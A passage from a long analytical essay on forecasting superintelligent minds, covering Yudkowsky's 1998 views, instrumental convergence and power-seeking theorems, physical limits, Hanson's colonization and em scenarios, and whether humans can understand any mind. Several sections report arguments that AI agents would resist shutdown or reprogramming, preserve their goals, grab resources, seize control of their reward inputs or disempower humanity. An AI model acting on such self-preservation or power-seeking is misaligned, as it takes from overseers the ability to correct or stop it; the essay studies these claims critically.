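Yudkowsky's essay for the same symposium also contains a confident prediction about what superintelligences would want. He was sure that the singularity would be good, and his reasoning was:

1. Questions of morality have true answers.
2. Superintelligent minds would be better than we are at finding those answers.
3. They would also be more likely to act on them.
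4. They would have the power to carry them out.
5. Therefore they would do what is right.

He concluded that if superintelligences exterminated humanity, their reasons would be so compelling that any victim upgraded to their level would agree. He also thought it a mistake to give an AI arbitrary goals, and told programmers never to try to control one "except with truthful logic". But he acknowledged that morality might instead be arbitrary and depend on the observer, in which case he could be "suicidally wrong".

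He later rejected the prediction, and in autobiographical posts from 2008 he described it as a serious error. By then he thought a superintelligence would pursue whatever its design made it pursue, whether or not that was good. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* treats a superintelligence that only wants paperclips as entirely possible, and advises readers not to look for a set of values that would convince every mind. In a 2023 article that the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow quotes in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Yudkowsky wrote that the most likely result of building superhumanly smart AI under anything like current conditions was that "literally everyone on Earth will die".

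Nobody has built a superintelligence, so neither view has been tested, but Yudkowsky cannot have been right both times about what such a mind would want. The third step of his 1998 argument was the weak one. A mind might know what people mean by "good" and not want to bring it about, much as an atheist can know what a religion forbids without feeling bound by it.

*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critical review of his record, reports an impression that some dramatic and confident belief about technology has guided his work at each stage of his career. The reversal is a good reason to discount his confidence, and anyone else's, about the goals of minds that don't exist yet. It also shows one way speculation can improve without new data. The third step was open to criticism in 1998, and Yudkowsky had written down the alternative himself. He was unwilling to give it much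 weight, although it led to practical advice opposite to his own.

### Predictions that do not need the goal

Hal Finney (1998) answered the claim that we would understand posthumans no better than insects understand humans by arguing that even insects have useful models of humans. Since insects may not understand anything, he took "understanding" to mean the working model of their surroundings that evolution has built into them. In a butterfly's model, a human is a large animal and a possible threat, so the butterfly keeps away. The model is accurate at its own level of detail, because some of the people who approach butterflies do want to catch them. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches thrive near humans with models just as crude. Finney concluded that we could expect to infer some simple things about posthumans without coming close to understanding their thoughts.

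Finney was right that a mind can predict something about another mind without understanding it. But this gives us little reason to trust our predictions about posthumans. Evolution shaped the butterfly's reaction over countless encounters with large animals, and nobody has encountered a posthuman. Finney's examples also include only insects that survived. The Rocky Mountain locust swarmed across the North American plains in the 1870s. It had vanished by the early twentieth century, probably because settlers farmed the river valleys where it laid its eggs, and its defenses against birds would not have helped it detect that threat.

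Instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue similar means, is an attempt to find simple predictions of this sort by reasoning. Arbital introduces it with a traveller who lands on a distant planet and finds a huge structure of metal pipes and superconducting cables. She can't tell what it is for, but she can guess that somebody built it and wanted to move materials and energy efficiently, because many different projects require that.

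The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the argument about AI in 2008, and Bostrom gave it a more general form in 2012. It can be put in three steps:

1. A capable agent chooses the course of action that it expects to serve its final goal best.
2. For a wide range of final goals, the best course includes some of the same intermediate aims. Everything an agent does takes space, time, matter and energy, so more of them will usually help. An agent that somebody destroys, or reprograms to want something else, will usually achieve less of what it wanted.
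3. Therefore a wide range of capable agents will try to acquire resources, stay in existence and keep their goals.

None of this requires a separate desire for resources. As Arbital points out, nearly everyone on an aeroplane bought a ticket because they wanted to go somewhere, not because they have a drive to buy tickets.

If the thesis is true, the forecaster often doesn't need the probabilities for motives that Clemmensen could not supply. If an action is at least 90% likely under every motive, it is at least 90% likely overall, however the motives are weighted. If it is that likely only under a group of motives that the forecaster thinks are 70% likely together, it is still at least 63% likely overall. Of the superintelligences on Clemmensen's list, the one that destroys itself would have no lasting use for resources, but even the one that goes into hiding would need a great many to keep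 rivals from appearing. The forecaster only needs to judge how likely the exceptional motives are as a group.

Arbital adds that human plans can set a minimum for what we expect a superintelligence to achieve, even if it uses a plan nobody has thought of. Suppose we can see a straightforward way for it to make 10^55 paperclips. If it wants only paperclips and is better than we are at getting them, we should expect it to make at least that many.

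However, a forecaster can predict that an agent will use a means only if it is better than the alternatives, not just better than doing nothing. A $20,000 flight would get someone to San Francisco, but nobody will buy it if there is a seat for $400. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's version needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and the flight example shows why that matters. The more specific the predicted means, the more likely it is that a better one exists, so predicting that an AI will acquire resources is safer than predicting that it will mine them with pickaxes.

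### How to count goals

The second step of the argument concerns a wide range of goals, and critics have asked how to measure that range. Arbital suggests considering all computer programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long that could serve as goals, and calling a strategy convergent if at least 90% of them seem to favour it. Nobody has done this count, which Arbital offers as a way to make an intuition more rigorous. The same entry warns that a claim about most possible goals does not predict what developers will build, since they might deliberately make one of the exceptions.

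Some researchers have tried to replace the intuition with theorems. The philosopher David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) uses a 2021 model by Alexander Turner and colleagues as its main example. Turner and colleagues treat power as the ability to reach valuable states in the future, and aim to show that keeping options open leads to more reward under most reward functions.

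For example, suppose an agent at a fork can go left to a single final state, or right to a junction from which it can reach any of three others. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways. In 18 of them the highest reward is on the right, so an agent that maximizes its reward goes right three times out of four. If the left path represents being switched off and a million possible states lie to the right, the agent does better by staying on under nearly every assignment.

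The original theorems assume a finite number of states and an agent that has already found the best policy. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later extended the approach to agents that choose less perfectly. Using the results as a forecast also requires assuming that we can learn about real rewards from shuffled ones, which is harder to defend. Developers who want a machine to accept being switched off will try to reward exactly that, and we cannot tell whether they will succeed from the share of shuffled rewards that would have favoured something else.

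Gallow reached a less dramatic result by a similar method. He imagines an agent called Sia and draws her desires at random, so that every possible world is equally likely to please her, and how much she likes one world is independent of how much she likes any other. Under these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of two acts, even if one is seizing resources and the other is leaving them alone.

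With more than two acts, a bias can appear. Suppose one act leads to a single world for certain, and two others are each a lottery over four equally likely worlds. If how much Sia likes each world follows a normal distribution, the certain act is her favourite about 40% of the time and each lottery about 30%. A lottery averages good and bad worlds, which tends to leave it in the middle. For the same reason, the certain act is also the most likely to be her least favourite.

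Gallow found biases towards leaving less to chance, preserving one's desires and making choices that allow more choices later. The last agrees with Turner's result. He found no bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the biases he did find give at best weak support to the view that superintelligence will probably end in catastrophe.

One reader objected that we should expect an agent to value similar worlds similarly. An agent that loves paperclips will like a world with a million and one of them about as much as a world with a million. Gallow agreed that his probability distribution over desires was the right thing to object to, but asked which distribution he should use instead.

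The objection and the reply are both good. Independent draws produce an agent unlike anyone's idea of a mind with a goal. But anyone who says that "most goals" favour acquiring resources assumes some way of counting goals, and a different way of counting can change the answer. Clemmensen's uniform distribution had the same problem.

### Some power and total power

Even if the counting problem had a solution, Thorstad thinks the usual argument would conflate several claims. One is that certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. Another is that a wide range of agents would pursue those things. A much stronger claim is that they would pursue them to such a degree that their success would permanently disempower humanity.

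Thorstad illustrates the gaps with money, which would help him achieve many of his aims. He would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent usually has several goals, and a means that serves one may damage another. In the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. A state may seek power without obliterating all its competitors, since it may also care at least a little about their people. Cappelen and colleagues say the exact force of convergence arguments is still under investigation.

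Thorstad's stronger claim matters a great deal for judging how dangerous AI is, but speculation can be informative without it. An economist who predicts that most people will accept a pay rise relies on the weaker claim about what agents pursue, and will usually be right. A weak prediction about superintelligence, however, may not tell us much. For example, the prediction that it will acquire some resources is also true of ordinary businesses. To predict what the world would look like, we would need to know how far a superintelligence would go, which depends on what else it cares about.

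One common argument for the stronger claim is that developers will accidentally give AI systems the wrong goals. Thorstad accepts that some error is likely, but points out that an agent could be misaligned just by caring slightly too much about whether people drink green tea. He doubts that the errors would be as large as the argument requires. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he calls far from the best, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research. This is decent evidence that a language model can identify what such an instruction leaves out, but much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would do, because a system can describe the right action in conversation and choose differently when it has a task to complete. Yudkowsky's mistake in 1998 was to assume too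 readily that an agent that knows what is right will want to do it.

### Easy and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to the problem in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which divides predictions into easy calls and hard calls. If you drop an ice cube into hot water, you can't predict where each molecule will end up, but you can predict that the ice will melt. They think it is hard to call when superintelligence will arrive or how it would defeat us, but easy to call that everyone will die if anyone builds it with methods like the present ones.

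They apply the same division to goals. They argue that no one can say which strange preferences a mind will acquire in training, but that it is easy to predict these won't be the ones its developers wanted. They mainly compare training to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and produced people who invented contraception. They then argue that different preferences would converge on similar behavior, because nearly any of them would be better served by using the matter and energy that humans need to live.

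Physicists have a stronger basis for predicting that an ice cube will melt than Yudkowsky and Soares have for their prediction. The molecules have vastly more melted arrangements than frozen ones, and a well-tested theory justifies treating the arrangements as equally likely. Yudkowsky and Soares need something comparable for preferences, but there is no agreed answer to Gallow's question about which distribution to use. Developers also don't pick preferences at random. They train a system, look at what it does and train it again.

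Reviewers disputed this part of the argument. The philosopher William MacAskill objected that a mind could have somewhat different values from those its makers intended without wanting to overthrow them, and thought the comparison with evolution understated how much control developers have. Clara Collier, reviewing the book for *Asterisk* magazine, thought its case depended on a sudden leap in capability, an assumption Yudkowsky and Soares did little to defend. If capability grows gradually, developers can study each generation of systems to learn how training shapes preferences before they build the next. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that those lessons would still hold once a system is strong enough to overpower humans.

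## The case that physics and competition limit any mind

Forecasts based on a superintelligence's goals are only as reliable as the guess about what those goals are. Some people who discussed the singularity in 1998 looked instead for limits that would apply to any mind, whatever its goals, and found them in the laws of physics and in competition between minds.

### What physics rules out

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who worked on quantum computing, was one of the thirteen people who commented on Vinge's idea, which he thought needed three hypotheses. The first, his "Dominant AI Hypothesis", is that within a few decades machines will dominate every area of life in which human superiority has mattered. The second, his "Incomprehensibility Hypothesis", is that if this happens, we can make no predictions beyond that point. The third, his "Defeatist Hypothesis", is that new technology will enable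 anything the laws of physics allow, so it is pointless to try to make predictions. Nielsen found the first highly questionable and the other two far too pessimistic. He wanted reasons to think some futures more likely than others, and did not ask for certainty.

Even if technology eventually enables everything physics allows, we can learn something about the distant future by finding out what physics forbids. Nielsen thought much of this work remained to be done, because people keep finding unexpected limits in existing theories.

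One of Nielsen's examples was signalling faster than light. Under special relativity, observers in relative motion can disagree about the order of two events if light could not have travelled from one to the other. If a signal travels faster than light for one observer, another will find that it arrived before it was sent, and two such signals could carry a message into the sender's own past. There is no evidence that this can happen and there are good theoretical reasons to reject it, so Nielsen concluded that even a dominant AI very likely could not signal faster than light.

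Physics also prevents any device from copying an unknown quantum state, a limit that two groups of researchers noticed in 1982. Suppose a machine turns the state |0⟩ into two copies, |0⟩|0⟩, and does the same for |1⟩. Quantum mechanics is linear, so the machine must turn the combination |0⟩ + |1⟩ into |0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩. But two real copies would be (|0⟩ + |1⟩)(|0⟩ + |1⟩), which also contains |0⟩|1⟩ and |1⟩|0⟩, so the machine has not copied the state. Nielsen pointed out that the proof uses only elementary facts that physicists had known since the 1920s. The limit therefore went unnoticed for half a century, which counts against Leitl's claim that known physics does not forbid very much.

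Nielsen's third example was a computer science problem called Succinct Circuit Value, which gives a short description of an enormous circuit and asks what the circuit will output. A description that fits on a few pages can specify more logic gates than there are atoms in the observable universe. Computer scientists have proved that ordinary computers have no general shortcut, since the time they need grows faster than any fixed power of the description's length. Complexity theorists expect the same to be true of quantum computers, but nobody has proved it, although Nielsen wrote that the proof covers them too.

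All these results exclude some futures but don't describe the technology in the ones that remain. They are only as secure as the theories behind them, and a superintelligence might find better theories. When physicists replaced Newton's mechanics, they kept nearly all its predictions at everyday speeds, but a new theory could allow exceptions under extreme conditions. A forecaster should therefore treat the physical exclusions as very probable but not certain.

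Nielsen admitted that such constraints were "arguably not so interesting". He was unsure whether anyone could say much about social, political and economic institutions after the singularity, since people struggle to forecast them even in their own society.

Vinge replied with a conjecture he had made before, possibly through a character in a story. He suggested that after the singularity, people might be able to attain any goal that a human can state and whose success someone can objectively measure. He accepted that Nielsen had found clear goals that are unattainable, though he still expected extreme successes. A machine that copies unknown quantum states is easy to specify and test, but nobody can build it if quantum mechanics is right. Conflicting goals are also a problem, because if two people each want to be the sole owner of the Moon, at most one can succeed.

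We could repair the conjecture by limiting it to goals that physics permits and that no equally capable agent opposes. It would still be a bold claim about what could happen. For instance, it would imply that somebody could cure every disease that physics allows anyone to cure, but we could not infer from it whether anyone would want to.

### Exploratory engineering

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer who popularized the idea of building things atom by atom, used a method he called exploratory engineering, which asks what future technology could do rather than what it couldn't. In a passage that Hanson quotes in *My Critique Of Drexler* (2013), Drexler says it studies "the timeless implications of known physical law", in contrast to the time-bound consequences of human actions.

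Drexler's standard example is spaceflight, as quoted in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009). Early in the twentieth century, nobody had the engineering and metalworking skill to build a large rocket. But engineers understood the physics of propulsion and could estimate the strength and weight of aluminium structures fairly well. Those who studied the matter were confident that multistage chemical rockets could reach orbit.

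The Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, whom Drexler credits with using the method, published the main equation in 1903:

Δv = u ln(m₀/m₁),

where Δv is the speed a rocket gains, u is the speed of its exhaust, and m₀ and m₁ are its masses before and after the burn. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 km/s, allowing for gravity and air resistance. If the exhaust leaves at 3 km/s, a single-stage rocket must start at about 23 times its final mass, so its tanks, engines and cargo can make up only about 4% of the total. If it has two stages and drops the first when that stage is empty, each stage needs a ratio of only about 4.8. That leaves 21% of the mass at each ignition for everything except fuel, which is far easier to achieve with aluminium.

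A sound design of this kind gives a lower bound on capability. If one rocket that obeys known physics can reach orbit, future engineers can do at least that well, and any better design will only raise the bound. An essay on Nanotechnology Now quotes Drexler's modest aim of describing "lower bounds to the performance achievable with physically possible classes of devices". The explorer can choose a clumsy, wasteful design with wide safety margins, because it only has to be workable and nobody has to build it.

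In *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Luke Muehlhauser and Bill Hibbard list several successes for the method. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman argued that known physics would let people write the whole *Encyclopaedia Britannica* on the head of a pin, and in 2007 Israeli scientists printed the Hebrew Bible on an even smaller area. Alan Turing worked out what mechanical computers could and could not do before anyone knew how to build one. Since the 1980s, researchers have found algorithms for quantum computers that nobody could yet build. These successes are good evidence that the method can work, but to learn how often it fails, somebody would also have to count the designs that looked sound on paper and turned out to be impossible.

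Exploratory engineering also leaves out who will build a device, when, and what people will do with it. In his critique, Hanson thought that little in Drexler's book *Nanosystems* was likely to be very wrong. He accepted that atomically precise factories were possible and would probably shorten supply chains and bring the cost of making another copy of most products close to the cost of energy, cooling and raw materials. But he thought this was consistent with technology growing at its current rate for a few more centuries, or at a tenth of that rate for millennia. He guessed that engineers had covered between 10% and 30% of the distance to such factories in 27 years and had one to three centuries to go.

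Hanson thought Drexler had argued carefully that the technology was possible but had given no argument that it would arrive suddenly. He also criticized Drexler for expecting most people to be satisfied once they were much richer, a view most economists no longer hold. Drexler's calculations could not settle either question. One of Hanson's readers replied that progress might well speed up if advanced machine intelligence did the work, so even the technology's arrival date depends on what kinds of minds exist by then.

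Drexler has made a broader claim, recorded in Edge's *Drexler's Law*: "Physical technology evolves toward limits set by physical law." If he is right, we can use physical limits to predict roughly where technology is heading, as well as what it cannot do. But this is a claim about history and does not follow from physics alone. It holds only if somebody keeps wanting better technology and nothing stops them.

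Muehlhauser and Hibbard extended the method from devices to minds. They admitted that this went a bit beyond Drexler's definition. They discussed agents based on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable universe that fits its observations, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run the full model, so they discussed only versions that need finite computation.

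In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed that several kinds of such agents would take direct control of the inputs that signal their reward, much as rats in 1950s experiments neglected to eat while they kept pressing a lever that stimulated their brains. Daniel Dewey showed that an agent that depends on people for its rewards would try to replace them with a more reliable mechanism. But Ring and Orseau also found types of agent that would not take control of their inputs, and Hibbard gave conditions under which an agent would avoid doing so. One condition is that the agent's goal concerns the state of the world, as its own model represents it, rather than a reward signal.

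These results are much more interesting than a limit on signalling speed because they concern how an agent behaves. They also show that its behavior depends on its design, so a forecaster has to know whether a superintelligence will maximize a reward signal before using them to predict what it will do. Muehlhauser and Hibbard reported that some experts doubted that approximating AIXI would lead to human-level AI.

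### The cost of erasing a bit

Physics also sets upper bounds on computation. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat:

E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature of the surroundings. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. In 2012 physicists in Lyon came close to this limit in an experiment with a single microscopic bead.

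A superintelligence that captured the entire output of the Sun, 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and ran its computers at room temperature could erase at most 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second. A 256-bit encryption key has about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ possible values. If trying each one required a single erasure, trying them all would take roughly 3 × 10²² years, about two trillion times the age of the universe. This calculation requires no knowledge of the machine's design or goals.

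There are ways around the bound. A colder computer needs less energy for each erasure, and in principle a computer can do much of its work reversibly, without erasing anything. A superintelligence might also find a weakness in the cipher that makes the search unnecessary.

We can infer almost nothing from the calculation about how a mind would behave. With 10⁴⁷ erasures a second, it could prove theorems, simulate billions of happy people or play chess against itself. At most, we can infer that if a mind wants as much computation as possible and cannot avoid erasing bits, it has a reason to gather energy and keep cool.

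### Selection at the frontier

Competition might narrow the possibilities further. An agent may have many options, most of which would cause it to lose its place to a rival. A forecaster who can work out which behaviour survives does not need to know what each agent wanted. *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) describes biology in these terms. Genes coordinate within a body and creatures within a tribe, but on larger scales they compete for scarce resources with little coordination, so biologists can reason from hard limits and natural selection.

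Hanson had already applied the idea to space in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998), the mathematical paper he offered Leitl and Clemmensen in July 1998. Leitl presumably knew it, since Hanson thanks him for comments in the acknowledgements. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* models a wave of colonization spreading from one origin. A "seed" lands at an "oasis", such as a star, and grows into a colony, which then launches more seeds.

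Hanson assumes that nothing travels faster than light, that colonists' values vary or mutate, and that each colony is free to act on its own values. He also assumes that nobody can enforce property rights in an unsettled oasis, so the first seed to arrive keeps it. In his model, technology has stopped changing, which he finds plausible once physical laws are well known and designers have explored most of the possibilities. He further assumes that the colonization wave has been spreading long enough for selection to determine who is at the front.

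Suppose a colony launches N seeds and, on average, one in A survives the flight. The colony then has an average of G = N/A surviving offspring. If its seeds travel a distance x, and the time from one landing to the next is T, the colony's line advances at a speed of x/T. Hanson argues that colonists at the leading edge will end up using the strategy that maximizes x/T while keeping G at 1 or more.

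If G were above 1 at the front, some colonists could launch slightly earlier, with fewer seeds, and still keep up their numbers. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new front, and others could then overtake them in the same way. This stops only when G equals 1. Hanson's first result is therefore that each colony at a stable front has, on average, one seed that survives to found another colony, however many it launches.

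For example, suppose a new colony starts with enough resources to build one seed and doubles them every ten years. Its seeds fly ten light years at half the speed of light, and one in a thousand survives. If the colony waits 100 years, it can launch about a thousand seeds and expect one survivor. The flight takes 20 years, so its line advances ten light years every 120 years. A colony that waits 150 years can expect about 33 survivors, but its line needs 170 years for each step. After ten thousand years, the slower line is about 250 light years behind. The colonists who launch sooner will be in front whether they value speed for its own sake, are fleeing their neighbours or want to spread a religion.

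In Hanson's model, if seeds face a constant risk per unit of distance, making each one twice as penetrating reduces the number a colony has to launch to its square root. At the leading edge, a trillion plain seeds are therefore only as effective as a million of the tougher kind. Colonists who fall behind but keep their ancestors' preferences hurry to catch up with the front instead of building lasting civilizations where they are. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

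He hoped this would explain why a wave could already have passed our part of the galaxy and left so much unused. He cited a survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars, which found that local matter intercepted less than 1% of each star's light. His model also makes predictions that astronomers could check: a frontier of activity at some possibly very large distance, a nearby shortage of resources that could support fast growth, and perhaps some abandoned machinery.

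Hanson claimed too much when he described the paper as a derivation from first principles. The mathematics shows what follows from his assumptions, which he says in the paper are not the only reasonable ones. He also lists several things he left out, including slower waves of colonists with different preferences and possible coordination between colonies.

### One mind or many

Clemmensen replied that Hanson's paper assumed several superintelligences that wanted to expand, when they might all choose to merge. The objection about wanting to expand is the weaker one, because Hanson needs only some colonists who expand and enough variation for selection to work on. If 99% of superintelligences stay at home, the remaining 1% will still form the frontier.

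The complaint about numbers is much stronger. A single superintelligence could send out copies with identical values and forbid them to change, so there would be no variation in values for selection to act on. Superintelligences that merged could do the same, provided they could stop any that refused. Ten years later, Hanson made a similar point when he wrote that the mix of "personalities" among our descendants depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. His prediction about the frontier therefore depends on weak coordination, and his model does not estimate how likely that is.

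Selection also needs time to work. The Oxford researchers Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg argue in *Eternity in six hours* that any civilization able to settle other stars could also settle other galaxies. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* calls their work a striking example of exploratory engineering. *Space races* contrasts such long-range settlement with Hanson's model, in which short hops produce many generations and so give selection time to act. If seeds fly directly to distant galaxies, there may be only a few generations, and competition among the colonists could lead to different strategies. A result about what is physically possible can therefore weaken a prediction about what competition will select.

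Another difficulty is that selection at the frontier acts on what colonists do, not why they do it. Someone who wants to fill the galaxy with happy people has as much reason to arrive first as someone who only wants to spread, and can put off making anyone happy until the race is over. The two might behave the same way at the frontier yet leave completely different worlds behind them. Hanson's charred landscape depends partly on the assumption that colonists who fall behind keep the preferences that suited the frontier.

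Bostrom predicted expansion without relying on competition. In his 1998 comment on Vinge, he said he was reasonably confident that a superintelligence would start a spherical wave of colonization travelling at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He suspected there might not be several independent competing agents, but if there were, he expected economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour. His prediction of expansion fits instrumental convergence, since a mind with almost any large ambition could use more matter and energy.

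The two arguments partly support each other. Hanson's applies if there are many minds that coordinate weakly, and Bostrom's applies even if there is only one, so a forecaster who can't tell which will happen can still expect rapid expansion. The main exception is if all minds prefer to stay small and can prevent any others from expanding. But the arguments differ about what happens behind the frontier. Bostrom expected matter to be arranged however best served the dominant values, while Hanson expected large regions of unused resources. To choose between these predictions, a forecaster has to say how many minds there will be and whether their values stay fixed.

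### Emulated people

Hanson reached far more detailed conclusions by assuming far more about the minds. In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, he supposes that engineers learn to scan human brains and run them as software before anyone builds human-level AI in another way. He calls these people "ems". Hanson argues that much of economics and social science will still apply, since an em thinks and feels much like the person it came from. He then works out what happens when employers can copy a skilled worker as cheaply as they copy a program.

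In Hanson's scenario, competition between copies drives wages down to roughly what it costs to run an em. Most ems descend from fewer than a thousand humans, chosen for their productivity. A typical em runs about a thousand times faster than a human, and the economy doubles every month or so. Hanson thought this era might last only a year or two in ordinary time, though ems would experience it as millennia.

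This is close to Vinge's "weak superhumanity", so the book does not cover the case that Vinge considered more revealing. The blogger Scott Alexander, reviewing it in 2016, doubted that ems would stay so human under such intense competition. If employers could edit an em's mind to make it more productive, they would have a strong incentive to do so, and the social science would apply less and less. Other critics thought that human-level AI would arrive before brain emulation. Their view looks stronger now, because developers have since built very capable AI systems without scanning brains. Hanson's reasoning about cheap copies may still be useful, since companies can copy those systems too, but the parts that rely on human psychology are much less secure.

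### The price of detail

Each assumption about the minds makes a forecast more informative but less likely to be true. The limit on signalling speed requires no such assumptions. Hanson's frontier requires many colonists who differ, act independently and cannot enforce property rights in unsettled stars, and *The Age of Em* requires minds copied from ours. If a forecaster gives each of four independent assumptions a probability of 70%, the chance that all four hold is 24%. If one of them fails, the conclusion may still be true, but this argument no longer supports it.

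A forecaster can be nearly certain about the light-speed limit, fairly confident about expansion and doubtful about wages, and will assign better probabilities than someone who treats every physically possible future as equally likely. That meets Hanson's original test. Leitl's complaint was that such an improvement does nobody much good, and the safest claims do little to answer it, since hardly anyone would act differently after learning that a superintelligence cannot copy an unknown quantum state.

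The less certain claims can matter more. If uncoordinated settlement would use up resources that people care about, they would need to agree on property rights in distant stars before the first launch, because a colony that leaves early at close to the speed of light may be impossible to catch. Someone who gives Hanson's model only a one-in-four chance of being right could still think that worth knowing.

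## The case that humans can understand any mind

Forecasters describe future minds in concepts that people already have. If a superintelligence thinks in concepts that no human could grasp, those descriptions may leave out what matters most about it. Several writers deny that such concepts exist. They think our ancestors crossed the important threshold when they became able to think abstractly, and that minds beyond ours will differ only in size and speed.

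### What the goldfish lacks

Hanson made this case in his 1998 comment on Vinge's idea. To him, Vinge's comparison with goldfish seemed to rank all creatures on one scale of intelligence, on which none can understand those far above it. He countered that the best theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between restricted systems and general ones, which can express a wide range of claims and eventually compute a huge range of results. In his view, animals have impressive special skills but can barely abstract from their experience or communicate it. Humans acquired general language, perhaps because life in large tribes required keeping track of who said what about whom.

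In Hanson's view, one mind can understand the general nature of another if it can think abstractly at all and knows enough about minds. Humans, unlike goldfish, can think abstractly, and they can learn more about minds by studying them. Hanson accepted that understanding the most competitive new minds might require concepts nobody had yet developed, but he saw little reason to think nobody could explain those concepts to us. By September he also granted that higher technologies might make radically different "styles of cognition" possible.

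He pointed out how much people had learned about quantum computers in just a few years. This is decent evidence that we can understand machines that work on unfamiliar principles. But humans thought of quantum computers, so it isn't surprising that they can follow the idea.

Another of his examples is less convincing. He claimed that even some "really stupid computer intelligences" could understand almost anything if people explained it in enough detail, and that the program CYC needed less detail than most. CYC's developers had been entering common-sense facts by hand as logical statements since 1984. It could store a statement about grief and draw conclusions from it, but few people would say it understood grief. If this kind of processing counts as understanding, people can surely understand a superintelligence, but perhaps only as well as CYC understood its programmers.

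### Emulating a mind by hand

Damien Sullivan, another of the thirteen commentators, based a similar argument on the theory of computation. He imagined a being that found every theorem humans have proved as obvious as we find the number line. It could explore further and faster than we can, but he thought a broad-minded human with enough time could follow it. He compared the gap between this being and us to the gap between an Intel 8086 chip from 1978 and a Pentium from 1993, which differ in speed and memory. His example of a difference in kind was the one between any computer and a wristwatch.

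On 22 July 1998, Sullivan argued to Leitl that "if the computer can emulate me, I can emulate the computer." He was relying on Alan Turing's universal machine, an idealized computer that can carry out any computation given the right instructions and enough time and memory. According to the Church–Turing thesis, no mechanical procedure can compute anything that this machine can't. Sullivan thought it slightly incoherent to rely on these ideas when predicting AI and then imagine an AI that people were intrinsically unable to understand.

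His reasoning takes five steps:

1. A superintelligence that runs on a computer is carrying out a computation.
2. A universal computer can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory.
3. A person with pencil and paper can act as a universal computer.
4. So a person could carry out every step of the superintelligence's thinking.
5. So a person could understand whatever the superintelligence understands.

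Steps 1 to 4 are reasonable if we ignore how long people live and how much paper they would need. Step 5 replaces "can compute" with "can understand", which doesn't follow from the first four.

AlphaZero is a chess program from Google DeepMind that learned by playing against itself. In its published design, the neural network performs about 1.4 billion multiplications to assess one position. A person doing one multiplication every ten seconds, without sleeping, would finish in about 450 years. They would then have a score for the position and a list of promising moves, but they wouldn't know why the moves were promising.

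The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980. He imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. Some critics replied that the whole system, including the book, understands Chinese even if the man doesn't. They may be right, but Sullivan's argument requires the man himself to understand.

Universal computation is also too common to explain what makes humans special. In 2004 Matthew Cook published a proof that a row of cells can act as a universal computer even if each cell just switches on or off according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. Nobody thinks such a row of cells could understand physics, so understanding must require more than universality. Sullivan's argument gives no reason to think that humans have as much understanding as any mind could have.

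Sullivan acknowledged practical limits. He said people could compute anything "unless we run out of memory", and conceded that a detailed understanding might be obsolete by the time anyone reached it. He compared this to using an old chip to break encryption keys that a much newer chip changes every day. An understanding that arrived so late would be useless for forecasting, though a historian could still use it.

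Sullivan also thought Vinge was worried about being unable to imagine the possibilities, which is worse than being unable to tell which of them will happen. People in 1798 couldn't predict 1898, but Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, had already imagined preserving people so that others could revive them later. Sullivan thought people could work out some limits on the future and imagine many possibilities within them, one of which might be close to the truth. Imagining possibilities is useful because forecasters can only assign probabilities to possibilities they have thought of. This partly answers Leitl's worry that concepts like "death" might no longer apply.

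### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, defended the claim about understanding more carefully in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls people universal explainers because he thinks they can create new explanations by guessing and criticizing their guesses, and that no subject is permanently closed to this process. He argues that we can use computers to make up for another mind's advantage in speed or memory. In his view, claiming that such a mind could understand things we never could, even with that help, amounts to claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which is no better than believing in the supernatural.

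Deutsch doesn't infer understanding from computation alone, so the example of the man with pencil and paper doesn't refute him. He can also point out that human understanding extends well beyond the problems it evolved to solve. Humans evolved to find food, raise children and get along with each other, yet they have worked out how genes are copied and why stars shine, even though our ancestors gained nothing from being able to understand nuclear fusion.

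But the record can't show that human understanding extends to everything. If there were questions that humans couldn't even formulate, nobody would have listed them as failures. Sullivan acknowledged this when he added that if his thesis was wrong, he might never know. Deutsch, in his comparison with the supernatural, also assumes that anything with an explanation has one that humans can follow, which his opponents deny. A sceptic can believe that everything has a natural explanation and still doubt that humans could grasp every one.

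Even if Deutsch is right, his argument gives forecasters limited help because he, like Popper, doesn't think anyone can foresee the content of future discoveries. A person might be able to learn everything a superintelligence knows if it were willing to teach him, but only after it exists.

### Concepts out of reach

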